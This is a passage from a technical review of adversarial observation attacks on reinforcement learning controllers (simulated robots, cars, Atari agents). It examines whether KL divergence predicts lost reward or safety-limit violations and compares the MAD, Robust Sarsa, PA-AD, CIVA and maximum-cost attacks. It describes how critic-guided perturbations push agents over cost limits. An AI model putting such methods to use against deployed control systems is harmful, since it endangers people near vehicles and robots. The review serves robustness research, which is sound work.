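The KL divergence and the fall in expected Q are proportional for every shift in the mean action only if Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the policy's covariance, is proportional to H, the curvature of Q. The policy must therefore be more random in the directions where errors reduce Q less. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards randomness as well as return, pushes policies towards this. Its ideal policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α sets the weight on randomness and Q includes the bonus for later randomness. If Q is quadratic in the action,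 this policy is normal with Σ⁻¹ = H/α, and α times the KL divergence is exactly the fall in expected Q from shifting the mean. The ideal policy would also choose each of two equally good lanes with probability 0.5.

In designing the MAD attack, Zhang and colleagues assume that the policy's Σ is diagonal and the same in every state. A matrix like that can't represent a harmless direction that combines several joints, or one that becomes harmful near the target.

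### States where precision matters

Sometimes a small change of action doesn't matter, whatever its direction. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) measured how much small changes matter for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. They froze a trained policy, then trained an adversary to add small disturbances to its actions and a critic to estimate how likely the task was to fail. Each state's score is how much the estimated probability of failure rises when the adversary disturbs the demonstrated action there.

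In a hammering task, the score peaks just before the grasp, while the gripper is lining up with the handle. The gripper has not touched anything yet, but a small error then can make it drop the hammer later. Errors of similar size are often recoverable while the arm is still reaching, or once the gripper is well aligned and grasping the handle. An attack that moves the gripper command by the same amount in each phase produces the same action distance.

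Ciftci and colleagues also tested the scores by retraining the policies with more weight on high-scoring states. In simulation, success rose from 68% to 91% at stacking cubes and from 61% to 83% at hammering. Inserting a peg did not improve (26% before, 25% after), and they suggest that the original policy was already accurate in the critical states there. On a real robot, over 25 trials per task and policy, success rose from 56% to 76% at stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% at hanging a roll of tape on a hook. When they instead used closeness to the object to guess which states matter, and weighted those states more, average success over the four simulated tasks fell from 48.5% to 2%.

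These disturbances change the robot's actions directly. An observation attack may not be able to produce the one small error that would ruin a grasp, so a high score shows only that the state is sensitive.

### Changes that never reach the road

Many controllers that choose from a short list of actions always take the most probable one. Suppose the car gives "brake" a probability of 0.51 and "coast" 0.49, and an attack raises "brake" to 0.9999. The KL is 3.8, but the car brakes either way. If the attack instead lowers "brake" to 0.49, the KL is only 0.0008, but the car coasts. Wang and colleagues compute KL for discrete policies from probabilities like these, so the score can be large even when the agent always takes the most probable action and the attack never changes which action that is.

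Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019) found in *Minimalistic Attacks* that, for Atari agents, maximising an ordinary distance between the action probabilities under the true and false observations did not guarantee a different action. They instead used a margin, defined as the highest probability of any other action minus the probability of the originally chosen action, both under the false observation. If the margin is positive, the action has changed. They argue from Bellman's principle of optimality that a changed action must lower the return. This holds only if the original action was the single best one, so it fails when two lanes are equally good.

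Actuator limits have the same effect on continuous actions. Suppose the throttle accepts values from 0 to 1 and the software clips values outside that range to the nearest limit. If an attack moves the policy's mean output from 4 to 3, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the KL divergence is 2, but the throttle is still fully open in all but about 3 of every 100,000 draws.

### Feedback and inertia

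A controller that keeps observing can undo part of an error at the next step. Consider a lane-keeping policy that measures the car's distance from the centre of the lane and corrects a tenth of it at each step, with a random variation of 1 cm. An attack makes the car appear 20 cm further to the right than it is. At each step, the policy therefore moves the car 2 cm further left than it would from the same position without the attack, which is a KL of 2. Over 1,000 steps the total KL is 2,000, but the car settles 20 cm to the left, where it appears to be centred, instead of drifting 20 metres. This is because its apparent distance from the centre shrinks as it moves left. If the attack changes sides at every step, the total KL is the same, but the car is displaced by only about 1 cm. A 20 cm offset is harmless in a wide lane but might be harmful next to a parked lorry.

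In *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022) used three algorithms to train simulated agents to balance a pendulum, land a spacecraft and walk on two legs, then added random noise to the agents' actions. In at least seven of the nine cases, the return did not drop much, even when the noise was nearly as large as half the action range. They attribute this to the noise averaging zero and not depending on the state, which keeps its effects from accumulating. Such noise is a milder test than an attack, which can push actions in the same direction every time.

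Inertia also limits the effect of a brief action. A car weighs over a tonne, so turning the wheel for a hundredth of a second barely changes its path. *Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) proves more generally that, under smoothness assumptions, the effect of one action on the expected return shrinks in proportion to the length of the time step. As the time step approaches zero, the action value Q approaches the state value V for every action, so *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) uses the advantage per unit of time instead.

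A shorter time step reduces each action's effect on the return but not its KL. Suppose an attack holds the steering two standard deviations to the left for a whole drive. If the controller acts 100 times a second instead of 10, there are ten times as many actions and each matters a tenth as much, so the lost return is about the same, but the total KL is ten times higher.

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) give perhaps the most striking example of how little individual actions can matter. They trained simulated robots that could use only the largest or smallest value of each action, and these generally did about as well as robots with the usual Gaussian policies. They also trained extreme-only policies to imitate Gaussian ones, which worked on every task they tried except a walking humanoid. In every state, the TV between a Gaussian distribution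 and one that allows only two values is 1, and the KL is infinite. The actual difference in behaviour was smaller than these values suggest, because the Gaussian policies already favoured extreme actions on many tasks.

The exceptions included tasks that penalize large actions. A controller limited to extreme actions can swing a pole upright and balance it, but it is penalized at every step of balancing because it can't make small corrections. Seyde and colleagues note that switching between extremes on real hardware also uses more energy and requires more maintenance. The return won't reflect these effects if the reward function omits them.

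### How the policy's own randomness changes the score

In all the cases so far, the environment or the controller makes the change harmless. The score can also be large just because KL measures a shift in the mean relative to the policy's standard deviation. An attack that moves the mean throttle setting by 0.1 gives a KL of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 50 if it is 0.01.

Policies often become less random during training, so the same shift in the mean action can give a higher KL later on. A defence could also cut its KL a hundredfold by raising the standard deviation from 0.01 to 0.1, even if the attack still moved the mean action just as far. The Bhattacharyya distance, which Duan and colleagues prefer, has the same problem because it is a quarter of the KL for normal policies with a fixed covariance.

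TV also depends on the randomness, but it cannot exceed 1. It is 0.38 for the more random throttle policy and almost exactly 1 for the less random one. Maran and colleagues illustrate this with three pairs of normal distributions. In the first pair, TV is about 0.38 and the Wasserstein distance is 1. The distributions in the second pair are narrower, which raises TV to nearly 1 but leaves the Wasserstein distance at 1. In the third pair, the distributions are closer together, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.4, but TV is still nearly 1.

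The dependence on randomness can be useful. If a policy has learned to be precise exactly where precision matters, a shift of ten standard deviations is a warning sign. But a standard deviation gives no information about where precision matters if it is fixed or if an analyst adds it to a deterministic policy afterwards.

### What Wasserstein distance repairs

Wasserstein distance is in the units of the action itself, so it is 0.1 for both throttle policies. Maran and colleagues also prove a guarantee for it. They compare an expert with its imitator, but the result holds for any two policies, including a clean one π and an attacked one π′:

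J(π) − J(π′) ≤ ( L/(1−γ) ) · E[ W(s) ],  with s ~ d

W(s) is the Wasserstein distance between the two action distributions in state s, and d is again the distribution of states that the clean policy visits. L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the attacked policy's Q can change as the action changes. Suppose Q changes by at most 0.5 units of return per degree of steering, and an attack shifts a deterministic policy by 0.01° in every state. At γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 0.5 units. TV is 1 here, so a bound based on TV gives no useful information.

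The difficulty is that L may not be finite. The known condition that ensures it is

γ Lₚ (1 + L_π) < 1

where Lₚ limits how fast the environment can drive two similar situations apart in one step, and L_π limits how sharply the policy responds to a change of state. When γ is close to 1, this roughly requires differences between situations to shrink at every step, which Maran and colleagues call very demanding and often unrealistic. They also prove that smoothness of the environment and the policies is not enough by itself. For any fixed multiple of the average Wasserstein distance, however large, they can construct a smooth example where the loss is at least that much.

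A weaker guarantee still holds in smooth environments with bounded states and actions. It replaces the action shift W with W raised to a power. When Lₚ(1 + L_π) is above 1, that power must be below both 1 and −ln γ / ln(Lₚ(1 + L_π)). If Lₚ(1 + L_π) is 1.15 and γ is 0.99, the power must be below about 0.07, so making W a thousand times smaller lowers the bound by less than 40%.

Even where the stronger guarantee holds, Wasserstein distance does not show which direction is harmful. Steering shifts of 2° to the left and 2° to the right both have a distance of 2°, even when there is a ditch on the right. The elbow swing still gets a high score, and so does an alternating steering error that the car corrects at the next step.

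How Wasserstein distance ranks the lane change and the attack at the junction depends on the distances the analyst sets between actions. The lane change moves 0.98 of the probability from "left" to "right", while the attack at the junction moves 0.10 from "brake" to "drive on". The junction ranks as worse only if "brake" and "drive on" are more than 9.8 times as far apart as "left" and "right". Setting each distance to the difference in expected return between the two actions would do that, but it requires a critic.

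## How closely does divergence track lost reward in experiments?

In a 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues designed the MAD attack, which doesn't use a critic, and another attack that does. Comparing the two shows how much less damage an attacker does by maximising divergence instead of minimising expected return.

The second attack, Robust Sarsa, first learns the fixed policy's Q function from recordings of the policy in action. Training penalises Q functions that change sharply when the action changes slightly, because they would give the attacker unreliable directions. The attack then searches the allowed observations for the one that makes the policy choose the action with the lowest Q in the true state. Zhang and colleagues tried both attacks on undefended policies trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to control three simulated walking robots. The table gives the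 average reward over 50 episodes.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 2915 | 1505 | 779 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 4480 | 4469 | 914 | 927 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 5648 | 1140 | 1036 | 884 |

On Humanoid, MAD removed 78% of the reward and Robust Sarsa removed 80%. Random noise did no damage there, so maximising divergence found harmful perturbations. On Hopper, MAD removed 52% and Robust Sarsa 75%. On Walker2d, Robust Sarsa removed 80%, but MAD removed only 3%, hardly more than random noise.

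On Walker2d, MAD lowered the average reward by 150 units, while Robust Sarsa lowered it by 3,706. If MAD's search worked properly, its perturbation of any given state caused at least as much KL divergence as Robust Sarsa's would have. But Zhang and colleagues did not publish the KL divergence that either attack reached, so we can't rule out that the search failed on that policy. MAD also raised the standard deviation of reward across episodes from 38 to 716, which is roughly what we would see if two of the 50 episodes failed early and the other 48 were unaffected.

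A critic doesn't guarantee a strong attack either. Zhang and colleagues also searched for the observation with the lowest value under V, the value function PPO had learned during training. The average reward was still 4589 on Walker2d, and it rose to 5495 on Humanoid. They point out that V gives the value of the false state, while an attacker needs the value of taking the resulting action in the true state.

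### More robots, and Atari games

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, ran the comparison on four robots, and Robust Sarsa removed more reward than MAD on all of them. MAD, which they call MaxDiff, removed 55% of the reward on Hopper, 36% on Walker2d, 74% on HalfCheetah and 69% on Ant. Robust Sarsa removed 75%, 70%, 93% and 95%. Their Walker2d policy was different from the earlier one, but MAD again did little more damage than random noise. The policy earned 2869 under MAD and 3007 under noise, with standard deviations above 1,000.

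They also attacked undefended Atari agents in 13 combinations of game and training algorithm. One of the rival attacks, MinBest, lowers the probability of the agent's preferred action without using a critic. It beat MaxDiff in 12 of the 13 cases. In Boxing, MaxDiff lowered the score only from 96 to 95, while MinBest lowered it to 53. The exception was an agent trained on Seaquest with the A2C algorithm, where MaxDiff lowered the score from 1752 to 46 and MinBest to 356.

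So the lack of a critic can't fully explain MAD's weaker results. MaxDiff may have increased divergence partly through changes that did not displace the preferred action. MinBest may also be easier to optimise, since its objective generally has a useful gradient at the clean image, where the gradient of KL is zero.

Sun and colleagues' own attack, PA-AD, has two parts. One learns by trial and error which direction to shift the action probabilities to reduce the agent's reward. The other finds the observation that shifts them as far as possible in that direction. PA-AD was the strongest attack in all 13 Atari cases and on three of the four robots. A theorem in the paper supports this design by showing that at least one of the strongest attacks within the budget pushes the policy as far in that attack's direction as any allowed perturbation can. The size of a policy change therefore matters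 once the direction is right, but KL measures only the size.

Duan and colleagues compared different ways of measuring the change in action. In their baseline, PGD, the attacker samples one action under the true observation and one under the false observation, then increases the squared difference between them. Their own attack, DAPGD, increases the Bhattacharyya distance between the whole distributions. Both used 100 search steps against simulated cars:

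| Task | No attack | PGD | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| Drive in a circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.5 |
| Press buttons | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 |

Comparing whole distributions works better than comparing single samples. But none of the attacks in the paper used a critic, so the experiment does not show how DAPGD would compare with one that did. The paper also does not report the divergence each attack reached.

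The reported advantage of the Bhattacharyya distance over KL is harder to interpret. For normal policies with a fixed covariance, the two differ only by a constant factor. DAPGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would take identical steps with either measure from the same starting point. Either the cars' policies had a covariance that varied with the observation, or the difference came from chance or some other detail of the setup.

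### Divergence and lost reward in the same experiment

All these comparisons test whether maximising divergence is a good way to reduce reward. They don't record how much divergence each attack caused, which we need to know to judge divergence as a measure of harm. Wang and colleagues recorded both divergence and reward. They attacked DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment. They trained one agent to make a two-legged figure walk, one to play Pong, and one to play Crafter, a survival game that rewards unlocking achievements.

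They ran six attacks on each agent, for five episodes per attack. The attacks were MAD; DAPGD; UAP-RL, which adds the same pattern to every image; Illusory, which penalises easily detected changes; a version of PA-AD; and their own attack, CIVA. For CIVA, they first collected perturbations that lower the critic's estimate of future reward, then extracted the 32 directions that best summarise them. During an episode, CIVA searches only combinations of those directions.

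Each attack started at step 200 of a 1,000-step episode. In the table, KL is averaged from step 200 onwards, and the drop is the percentage of the whole episode's reward that the agent lost. The last row, which is not in the paper, is a rank correlation calculated from the published averages. It would be 1 if ranking the attacks by KL and by lost reward gave the same order, and −1 if the orders were opposite.

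| Attack | Walker: KL | Walker: drop | Pong: KL | Pong: drop | Crafter: KL | Crafter: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.753 | 1.8% | 0.155 | 66.7% | 1.837 | 19.8% |
| DAPGD | 0.775 | 18.8% | 0.080 | 9.5% | 1.960 | 9.9% |
| UAP-RL | 1.000 | 23.2% | 0.098 | 14.3% | 0.310 | 29.7% |
| Illusory | 1.018 | 16.5% | 0.138 | 23.8% | 1.562 | 19.8% |
| CIVA | 1.130 | 26.1% | 0.184 | 85.7% | 0.326 | 29.7% |
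| PA-AD | 1.350 | 17.4% | 0.069 | 19.0% | 0.913 | 19.8% |
| Rank correlation | 0.37 | | 0.83 | | −0.93 | |

On Pong, the three attacks with the highest KL also reduced reward the most, in the same order, and the two rankings differed only among the three weakest attacks. On the walker, PA-AD had the highest KL but ranked fourth for lost reward. On Crafter, apart from ties, attacks with higher KL reduced reward less.

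Six attacks are too few to establish any of these correlations firmly. If KL and lost reward were unrelated, a correlation of 0.37 or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, and one of 0.83 or more about 3% of the time. A single attack can also change a correlation substantially. Without MAD, the correlation on the walker falls from 0.37 to −0.10.

KL values are even less comparable between tasks. MAD produced a KL of 0.155 on Pong, where the agent lost two thirds of its reward, and a KL of 0.753 on the walker, where the agent lost 2%. No single KL threshold could separate harmful attacks from nearly harmless ones across these agents.

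Wang and colleagues also tested variants of CIVA on the walker, with one component changed in each:

| Version of CIVA | KL | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 1.130 | 26.1% |
| Predicted immediate reward in place of the critic | 1.054 | 4.8% |
| No smoothing over time | 0.798 | 26.8% |
| Search over all pixels, without smoothing | 0.730 | 12.6% |
| Random directions in place of the critic's | 0.058 | 6.9% |

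The first two rows have almost the same KL, but the full attack reduced reward more than five times as much as the second version did. Wang and colleagues say this is because the second version lowers the reward the agent expects at the next step without affecting its long-run return. The version with random directions did slightly more damage than the second version, though its KL was an eighteenth as large. The rank correlation between KL and lost reward is 0.2 over these five versions and 0.36 over all ten attacks on the walker.

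Even the lowest KL here, 0.058, is too high for the theorems to give a useful bound on lost return. At γ = 0.99, the tightest bound requires an average KL below 0.02 per step.

### Problems with these measurements

MAD is the attack that explicitly maximises KL, yet on the walker it reached the lowest KL of the six main attacks. The search probably went wrong. The algorithm in the paper's appendix starts from a perturbation of zero, where the gradient of KL is exactly zero. Each step follows the sign of the gradient, so a literal implementation would never move away from the clean image. The measured KL is well above zero, so the search must have moved. Rounding errors or randomness in the agent's internal state could have caused an arbitrary first step, or the code may differ from the published algorithm.

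The appendix gives DAPGD the same starting point, although Duan and colleagues add a little random noise first.

The starting point can affect the result even when the search moves. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) reports a test on agents that were training under attack, in which the attacker searched from many random starting points in each of 50,000 states. Midway through training, different starting points could produce quite different action distributions. A single search may therefore find much less divergence than the budget allows.

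The 1.8% drop in reward under MAD on the walker is therefore poor evidence that maximising KL does little damage. It is still valid data for the correlation, because even a badly optimised attack has a measurable KL and effect on reward. On Pong and Crafter, MAD reached the second-highest KL of the six, so the poor optimisation may have been limited to the walker.

The PA-AD baseline also differs from the original. The appendix describes a learned attacker that outputs the perturbation directly, without the separate step of choosing a direction that Sun and colleagues used. That might help explain why PA-AD, usually the strongest attack in their experiments, did only moderately well here.

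The published average rewards are also unusually regular. For Pong, the averages under all six attacks are whole numbers, and for Crafter, they all differ from the clean average of 10.10 by a whole number. Averages over five episodes would rarely come out that way unless the episodes were nearly identical or someone rounded the results. On Crafter, the strongest and weakest attacks differ by only two units of reward, so one more achievement in a few episodes could break the perfectly reversed order.

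### A comparison across twenty tasks

The *ARB4WM* benchmark covers far more tasks, but does not report KL values. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attacked four agents of the Dreamer type on ten robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld and ten tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which includes walking, balancing and catching. They averaged each result over 20 runs. Their five attacks had different objectives:

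- increase the KL between the clean and attacked action distributions;
- make the policy's actions more random;
- lower the critic's estimate of future reward;
- move the agent's internal state away from its clean value;
- increase the mismatch between the internal state the agent predicted and the one it infers from the image.

For each of the 80 combinations of agent and task, the strongest attack was the one that left the agent with the lowest average performance across a range of budgets. Lowering the critic's estimate was strongest in 32 cases, raising randomness in 28, maximising KL divergence in 12, and the remaining two objectives in 4 each.

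These counts understate the KL attack's strength, because it often lost narrowly. The next table shows the share of a fixed maximum score that two of the agents kept, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Agent and tasks | Random noise | Maximise KL | Lower the critic's estimate | Raise randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Dreamer, Control Suite | 0.819 | 0.351 | 0.350 | 0.381 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, Control Suite | 0.763 | 0.319 | 0.313 | 0.304 |
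| R2-Dreamer, MetaWorld | 0.873 | 0.587 | 0.497 | 0.468 |
| Dreamer-InfoNCE, MetaWorld | 0.930 | 0.519 | 0.427 | 0.436 |

Maximising KL divergence did about as much damage as attacking the critic on the Control Suite, but noticeably less on MetaWorld. The gap between the two attacks also widened when the attacker could alter only every second image. There, on four Control Suite tasks, Dreamer-InfoNCE scored 0.711 of the maximum under the KL attack and 0.616 under the critic attack.

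KL may also understate the harm from the attack on randomness. If the standard deviation of a one-dimensional normal policy rises tenfold and its mean stays the same, the KL from the clean policy to the attacked one is 1.8. Moving the mean by two standard deviations gives a larger KL of 2, though the much more random policy might well control a robot worse.

*ARB4WM*'s published algorithm also starts from the clean image, where the KL attack's gradient should be zero, so a single step should achieve nothing. Yet the one-step KL attack seems to have worked. The scores above average the one-step and ten-step versions of each attack. If the one-step version had done no more damage to R2-Dreamer on the Control Suite than random noise, the average would have been at least about 0.41, even if the ten-step version had left no reward at all. The reported average is 0.351. Randomness in the agents'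 internal states may have provided a usable gradient.

### Counting changed actions

In *WMAttack*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the action flip rate, a cruder measure than KL that records how often the attack changes the agent's action. They built an automated search for strong attack settings and compared it with a random search and an earlier automated method, Claudini. The table gives averages for DreamerV3 agents on 26 Atari games and 20 Control Suite tasks. The drop is normalised and can exceed 1.

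| Search method | Atari: flip rate | Atari: drop | Control Suite: flip rate | Control Suite: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.377 | 0.446 | 0.721 | 0.352 |
| Claudini | 0.400 | 0.497 | 0.705 | 0.319 |
| WMAttack | 0.660 | 1.034 | 0.800 | 0.682 |

Within each set of tasks, the three methods ranked in the same order by flip rate as by the drop in reward. This is the best result for using action change to rank methods, but the agreement is partly due to the design of WMAttack, whose search favors changed actions as well as lost reward.

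The flip rate was a poor guide to the amount of damage. On the Control Suite, WMAttack changed actions only 11% more often than random search but caused almost twice the drop in reward. Comparing flip rates between the two sets of tasks is also misleading, since random search changed actions nearly twice as often on the Control Suite as on Atari but reduced reward less.

The ranking was also less reliable when the attacks were closer in strength. Guo and colleagues compared four versions of their search on Atari after its first round. The three strongest had reward drops of 0.770, 0.744 and 0.687, and flip rates of 0.573, 0.580 and 0.604, so the one that changed the most actions did the least damage. These differences are small and could be noise.

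### No correlations for single states or episodes

None of these studies reports how well divergence predicts lost reward from one state to the next, or from one episode to the next. Averages for each attack can't show this. Suppose an attack keeps KL high throughout a drive and also causes a crash. Average KL and average lost reward would both be high, but KL may have been no higher at the moment that led to the crash than on the empty road before it.

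Wang and colleagues come closest to looking at single states. They plot KL and accumulated reward over time, and for Pong they show the scores the agent gave each action at three moments. At step 300, Illusory changed the scores but not the selected action. CIVA changed the selected action at all three moments. Wang and colleagues suggest that these changes in action explain why CIVA's high KL coincided with a large loss of reward, but three hand-picked moments can only illustrate that explanation.

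*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an earlier study, reports the same difficulty with harmless changes. Its test gave each image ten different backgrounds and measured the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the resulting action distributions. The background was irrelevant to the task, so an ideal agent would have ignored it. The paper warns that two policies can have a large divergence and still be "semantically similar", which makes this comparison of their robustness inconclusive.

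### Where the proxy does well

Maximising divergence did nearly as much harm as the best critic-based attack on Humanoid and on the Control Suite average in *ARB4WM*, and it reduced the A2C agent's Seaquest score to nearly zero. KL divergence also ranked the attacks on DreamerV3's Pong agent fairly well by lost reward. Divergence tracked lost reward much less closely for Walker2d in both PPO studies, for Boxing, and for DreamerV3 on the walker and Crafter. The MetaWorld results fall in between.

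The task alone doesn't explain this pattern. In Pong, MaxDiff lowered the A2C agent's score by only 2 points, from 20, in Sun and colleagues' experiments, while MAD lowered DreamerV3's by 14, from 21, in Wang and colleagues'. The agents differed, and Wang and colleagues' attack budget was almost 190 times larger (0.094 of the brightness range, compared with 0.0005). With a large budget, a KL attack may change the policy so much that the direction of the change hardly matters.

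MAD barely did better than random noise on Walker2d, which has to stay upright just as a humanoid does. This counts against another possible explanation, that divergence works best where most large changes of action are bad, as they probably are when an agent has to stay upright. To separate these explanations, someone would have to vary the budget on a single agent and record both the KL and the lost reward at each setting.

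## Does a large divergence mean that safety limits are broken?

An attack that slows a car down lowers its reward but often makes it safer, while one that speeds it up can raise its reward and break the speed limit. KL divergence doesn't distinguish between these attacks because it ignores the direction of the change in action.

Suppose a car cruises at 48 km/h on a road with a limit of 50. Its reward is the distance it covers, and it incurs a cost of 1 for every step above the limit. The policy sets the throttle with a standard deviation of 0.1. If an attack raises the mean throttle by 0.1, the car settles at 53 km/h, and if it lowers the mean by 0.1, the car settles at 43. Both attacks produce a KL divergence of 0.5 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the faster car has a cost of nearly 1,000 and the slower car has none.

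Now suppose the policy network reacts more strongly in one direction, so that within the budget an attacker can lower the throttle by 0.15 but raise it only by 0.1. The MAD attack lowers the throttle, because that gives the larger KL divergence, 1.125. The car then drives at about 40 km/h and never breaks the limit.

### Policies that earn more by breaking the limit

Liu and colleagues describe this conflict in terms of "tempting" policies. Among the policies whose expected cost stays within the limit κ, π* is the one with the highest expected return. A tempting policy is any policy with a higher expected return than π*. Every tempting policy therefore breaks the limit, because no policy within the limit has a higher expected return than π*.

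If the limit κ is loose enough that the highest-reward policy satisfies it, no tempting policies exist, and ordinary reinforcement learning would find a safe policy without any cost signal. Liu and colleagues consider only problems where tempting policies do exist.

Any attack that raises the return of π* must therefore also push its cost over the limit. No similar result holds for divergence, because an attack can move π* a long way towards policies with lower return, many of which are safe.

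Liu and colleagues' other result, that π* uses its whole cost allowance, has a short proof. Suppose κ is 5, and someone proposes a policy that earns 100 at a cost of 2 as the best one permitted. A faster policy earns 130 at a cost of 60. Before each drive, toss a weighted coin and use the faster policy with probability

α = (5 − 2) / (60 − 2) ≈ 0.052

The average cost is now exactly 5 and the average return is 101.6, so the proposed policy wasn't the best. This construction needs a policy that can store the result of the coin toss for a whole drive. Liu and colleagues note that in most environments ordinary policies can also reach the limit exactly.

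Both results concern optimal policies, which trained policies only approximate. If a trained policy drives too cautiously, an attack could raise its return without breaking any safety limit.

### Attacks that use a critic for cost or reward

Liu and colleagues propose two attacks based on this analysis. The maximum-cost attack picks the allowed observation that makes the policy choose the action with the highest expected cost. The maximum-reward attack does the same with expected return:

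ν(s) = the ŝ in B(s) that maximises E[ Q(s, a) ],  with a ~ π(· | ŝ)

Here Q is the cost critic for the first attack and the reward critic for the second. The second attack maximises reward, as training does, which is an odd aim for an attacker, but it is not subject to the cost limit that applies during training.

Liu and colleagues tested these attacks on simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants". In the Run tasks, a robot earns reward for moving forward between two boundaries, and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a large circle, part of which lies outside the safe zone. They trained the policies with a cost limit of 5 and no defence against attacks, using PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO that penalises cost and adjusts the penalty to keep the policy within its limit.

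The baselines were random noise, MAD, and an adaptive version of MAD that attacks only in states where the cost critic predicts a high cost. Each table cell gives the average reward, then the average cost, over 50 episodes and five random seeds.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Adaptive MAD | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 0.2 | 553 / 16.7 | 501 / 0.0 | 559 / 3.7 | 625 / 184.0 | 625 / 184.1 |
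| Drone-Run | 346 / 0.0 | 347 / 20.5 | 351 / 48.3 | 345 / 1.8 | 340 / 79.0 | 359 / 78.8 |
| Ant-Run | 703 / 1.3 | 700 / 2.2 | 692 / 7.1 | 702 / 2.5 | 693 / 65.6 | 714 / 120.7 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 1.3 | 404 / 29.6 | 181 / 4.9 | 407 / 21.9 | 248 / 38.6 | 296 / 89.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 4.6 | 659 / 14.3 | 265 / 42.0 | 635 / 29.0 | 153 / 24.1 | 122 / 20.0 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 4.5 | 184 / 4.9 | 178 / 4.9 | 185 / 5.3 | 186 / 67.4 | 232 / 80.6 |

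On Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack raised the average cost from 0.16 to 184, while the reward rose from 561 to 625. An episode lasts 200 steps, so the car was probably speeding almost from the start. But the cost shows only whether the car exceeded the speed limit, not by how much. Reward on this task mostly measures progress, so the 11% rise suggests that the car went roughly 11% faster, and whether that would harm anyone depends on the road.

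MAD had nearly the opposite effect. It lowered the car's reward to 501 and its cost to 0.04, which is below the cost without an attack. Random noise raised the cost to 16.7. These results make sense if the car normally drives just below the speed limit, because noise will sometimes push it over the limit, while an attack that consistently slows it down will not.

### Does disruption keep a robot out of danger?

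Liu and colleagues suggest that MAD often fails to raise cost because a robot that performs its task badly may stay away from dangerous states. Their tests of an attack designed to minimise reward support this. The attack lowered the reward on all four tasks tested, Ant-Circle and the three Run tasks, while the average cost stayed between 0 and 1.2. On Car-Run, the reward was 497 and the cost was zero, almost the same as under MAD.

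The drone results fit this explanation less well. On Drone-Circle, MAD removed 62% of the reward and raised the cost to 42, the highest for any attack on that task in the table. On Car-Circle, it removed almost the same share of the reward, 59%, but the cost was only 4.9. Perhaps a car given bad commands tends to slow down or turn in a small circle, while a drone drifts out of the safe zone. On Drone-Run, MAD didn't reduce the reward, yet the cost rose from 0 to 48.

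The average cost of 4.9 on Car-Circle is within the limit of 5, but MAD still seems to have caused severe violations occasionally. The standard deviation is 24, which is what we would see if one episode in 25 had a cost of about 120 and the others had none.

MAD's effect on safety also depends on the training algorithm. Liu and colleagues used the same budget to attack Car-Circle policies trained with two other safe reinforcement learning algorithms, FOCOPS and CVPO. MAD was a weak attack on safety for the FOCOPS policy, with a cost of 19.9, but a strong one for the CVPO policy, where the cost was 49.3, close to the 51.5 under the maximum-reward attack.

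The critic-based attacks also sometimes failed. The maximum-reward attack is meant to raise the reward, but on Drone-Circle it cut the reward from 707 to 122. The theorem applies only if the attack raises the return, and the attack relies on a learned critic that can be wrong. The critic's estimates also assume that the policy will receive correct observations from the next step onwards, although the attack continues.

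In *TCRL*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on their own undefended policies for a ball and a car. The pattern on Car-Run was the same as before, with a cost of 0.2 under MAD, 54.5 under random noise and 282 under the maximum-cost attack, which also raised the reward from 814 to 882. MAD again had little effect on Car-Circle, where the cost was 0.4, compared with 25.6 under the maximum-cost attack.

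The results for the ball were mixed. On Ball-Circle, MAD raised the cost from 7.8 to 20.8, and the maximum-cost attack raised it to 76.4. On Ball-Run, the cost reached 49.0 under MAD but only 10.6 under the maximum-cost attack. The standard deviation for MAD on Ball-Run was 161, over three times the average, so a minority of episodes must account for most of that cost.

### Attacking only in risky states

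The adaptive version of MAD tests whether divergence predicts harm better near unsafe states. Liu and colleagues reason that a large change in action is unlikely to break a limit if the robot is far from any unsafe state. They therefore rank states by the cost critic's estimate of future cost and attack only the riskiest tenth. In the other states, the policy receives the true observation, so the divergence is zero.

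On Car-Circle, the attack changed only about a tenth of the observations, but the cost was 21.9, more than four times as high as under ordinary MAD. The reward was 407 instead of 181, so the robot also kept performing most of its task. The cost was higher on Car-Run as well, at 3.7 instead of 0.04. These two tasks suggest that the states in which the actions change can matter more than the total amount of change.

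But on the other tasks adaptive MAD did no better than ordinary MAD. Its cost was nearly equal on Ant-Circle and lower on the other three. On Drone-Run it was 1.8, compared with 48.3 under ordinary MAD. Ordinary MAD may be more harmful there because it disturbs the drone while the critic still predicts little danger, which pushes the drone into risky states. An attack that waits until the drone is near the limit can't do this, and the policy can recover whenever the attack stops.

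Adaptive MAD also pushes the car in whichever direction produces the larger KL divergence, so in a risky state it may push the car over the limit or away from it. The maximum-cost attack uses the cost critic to choose the direction, and on Car-Run it caused about 50 times the cost of adaptive MAD.

### When only some of the agents are under attack

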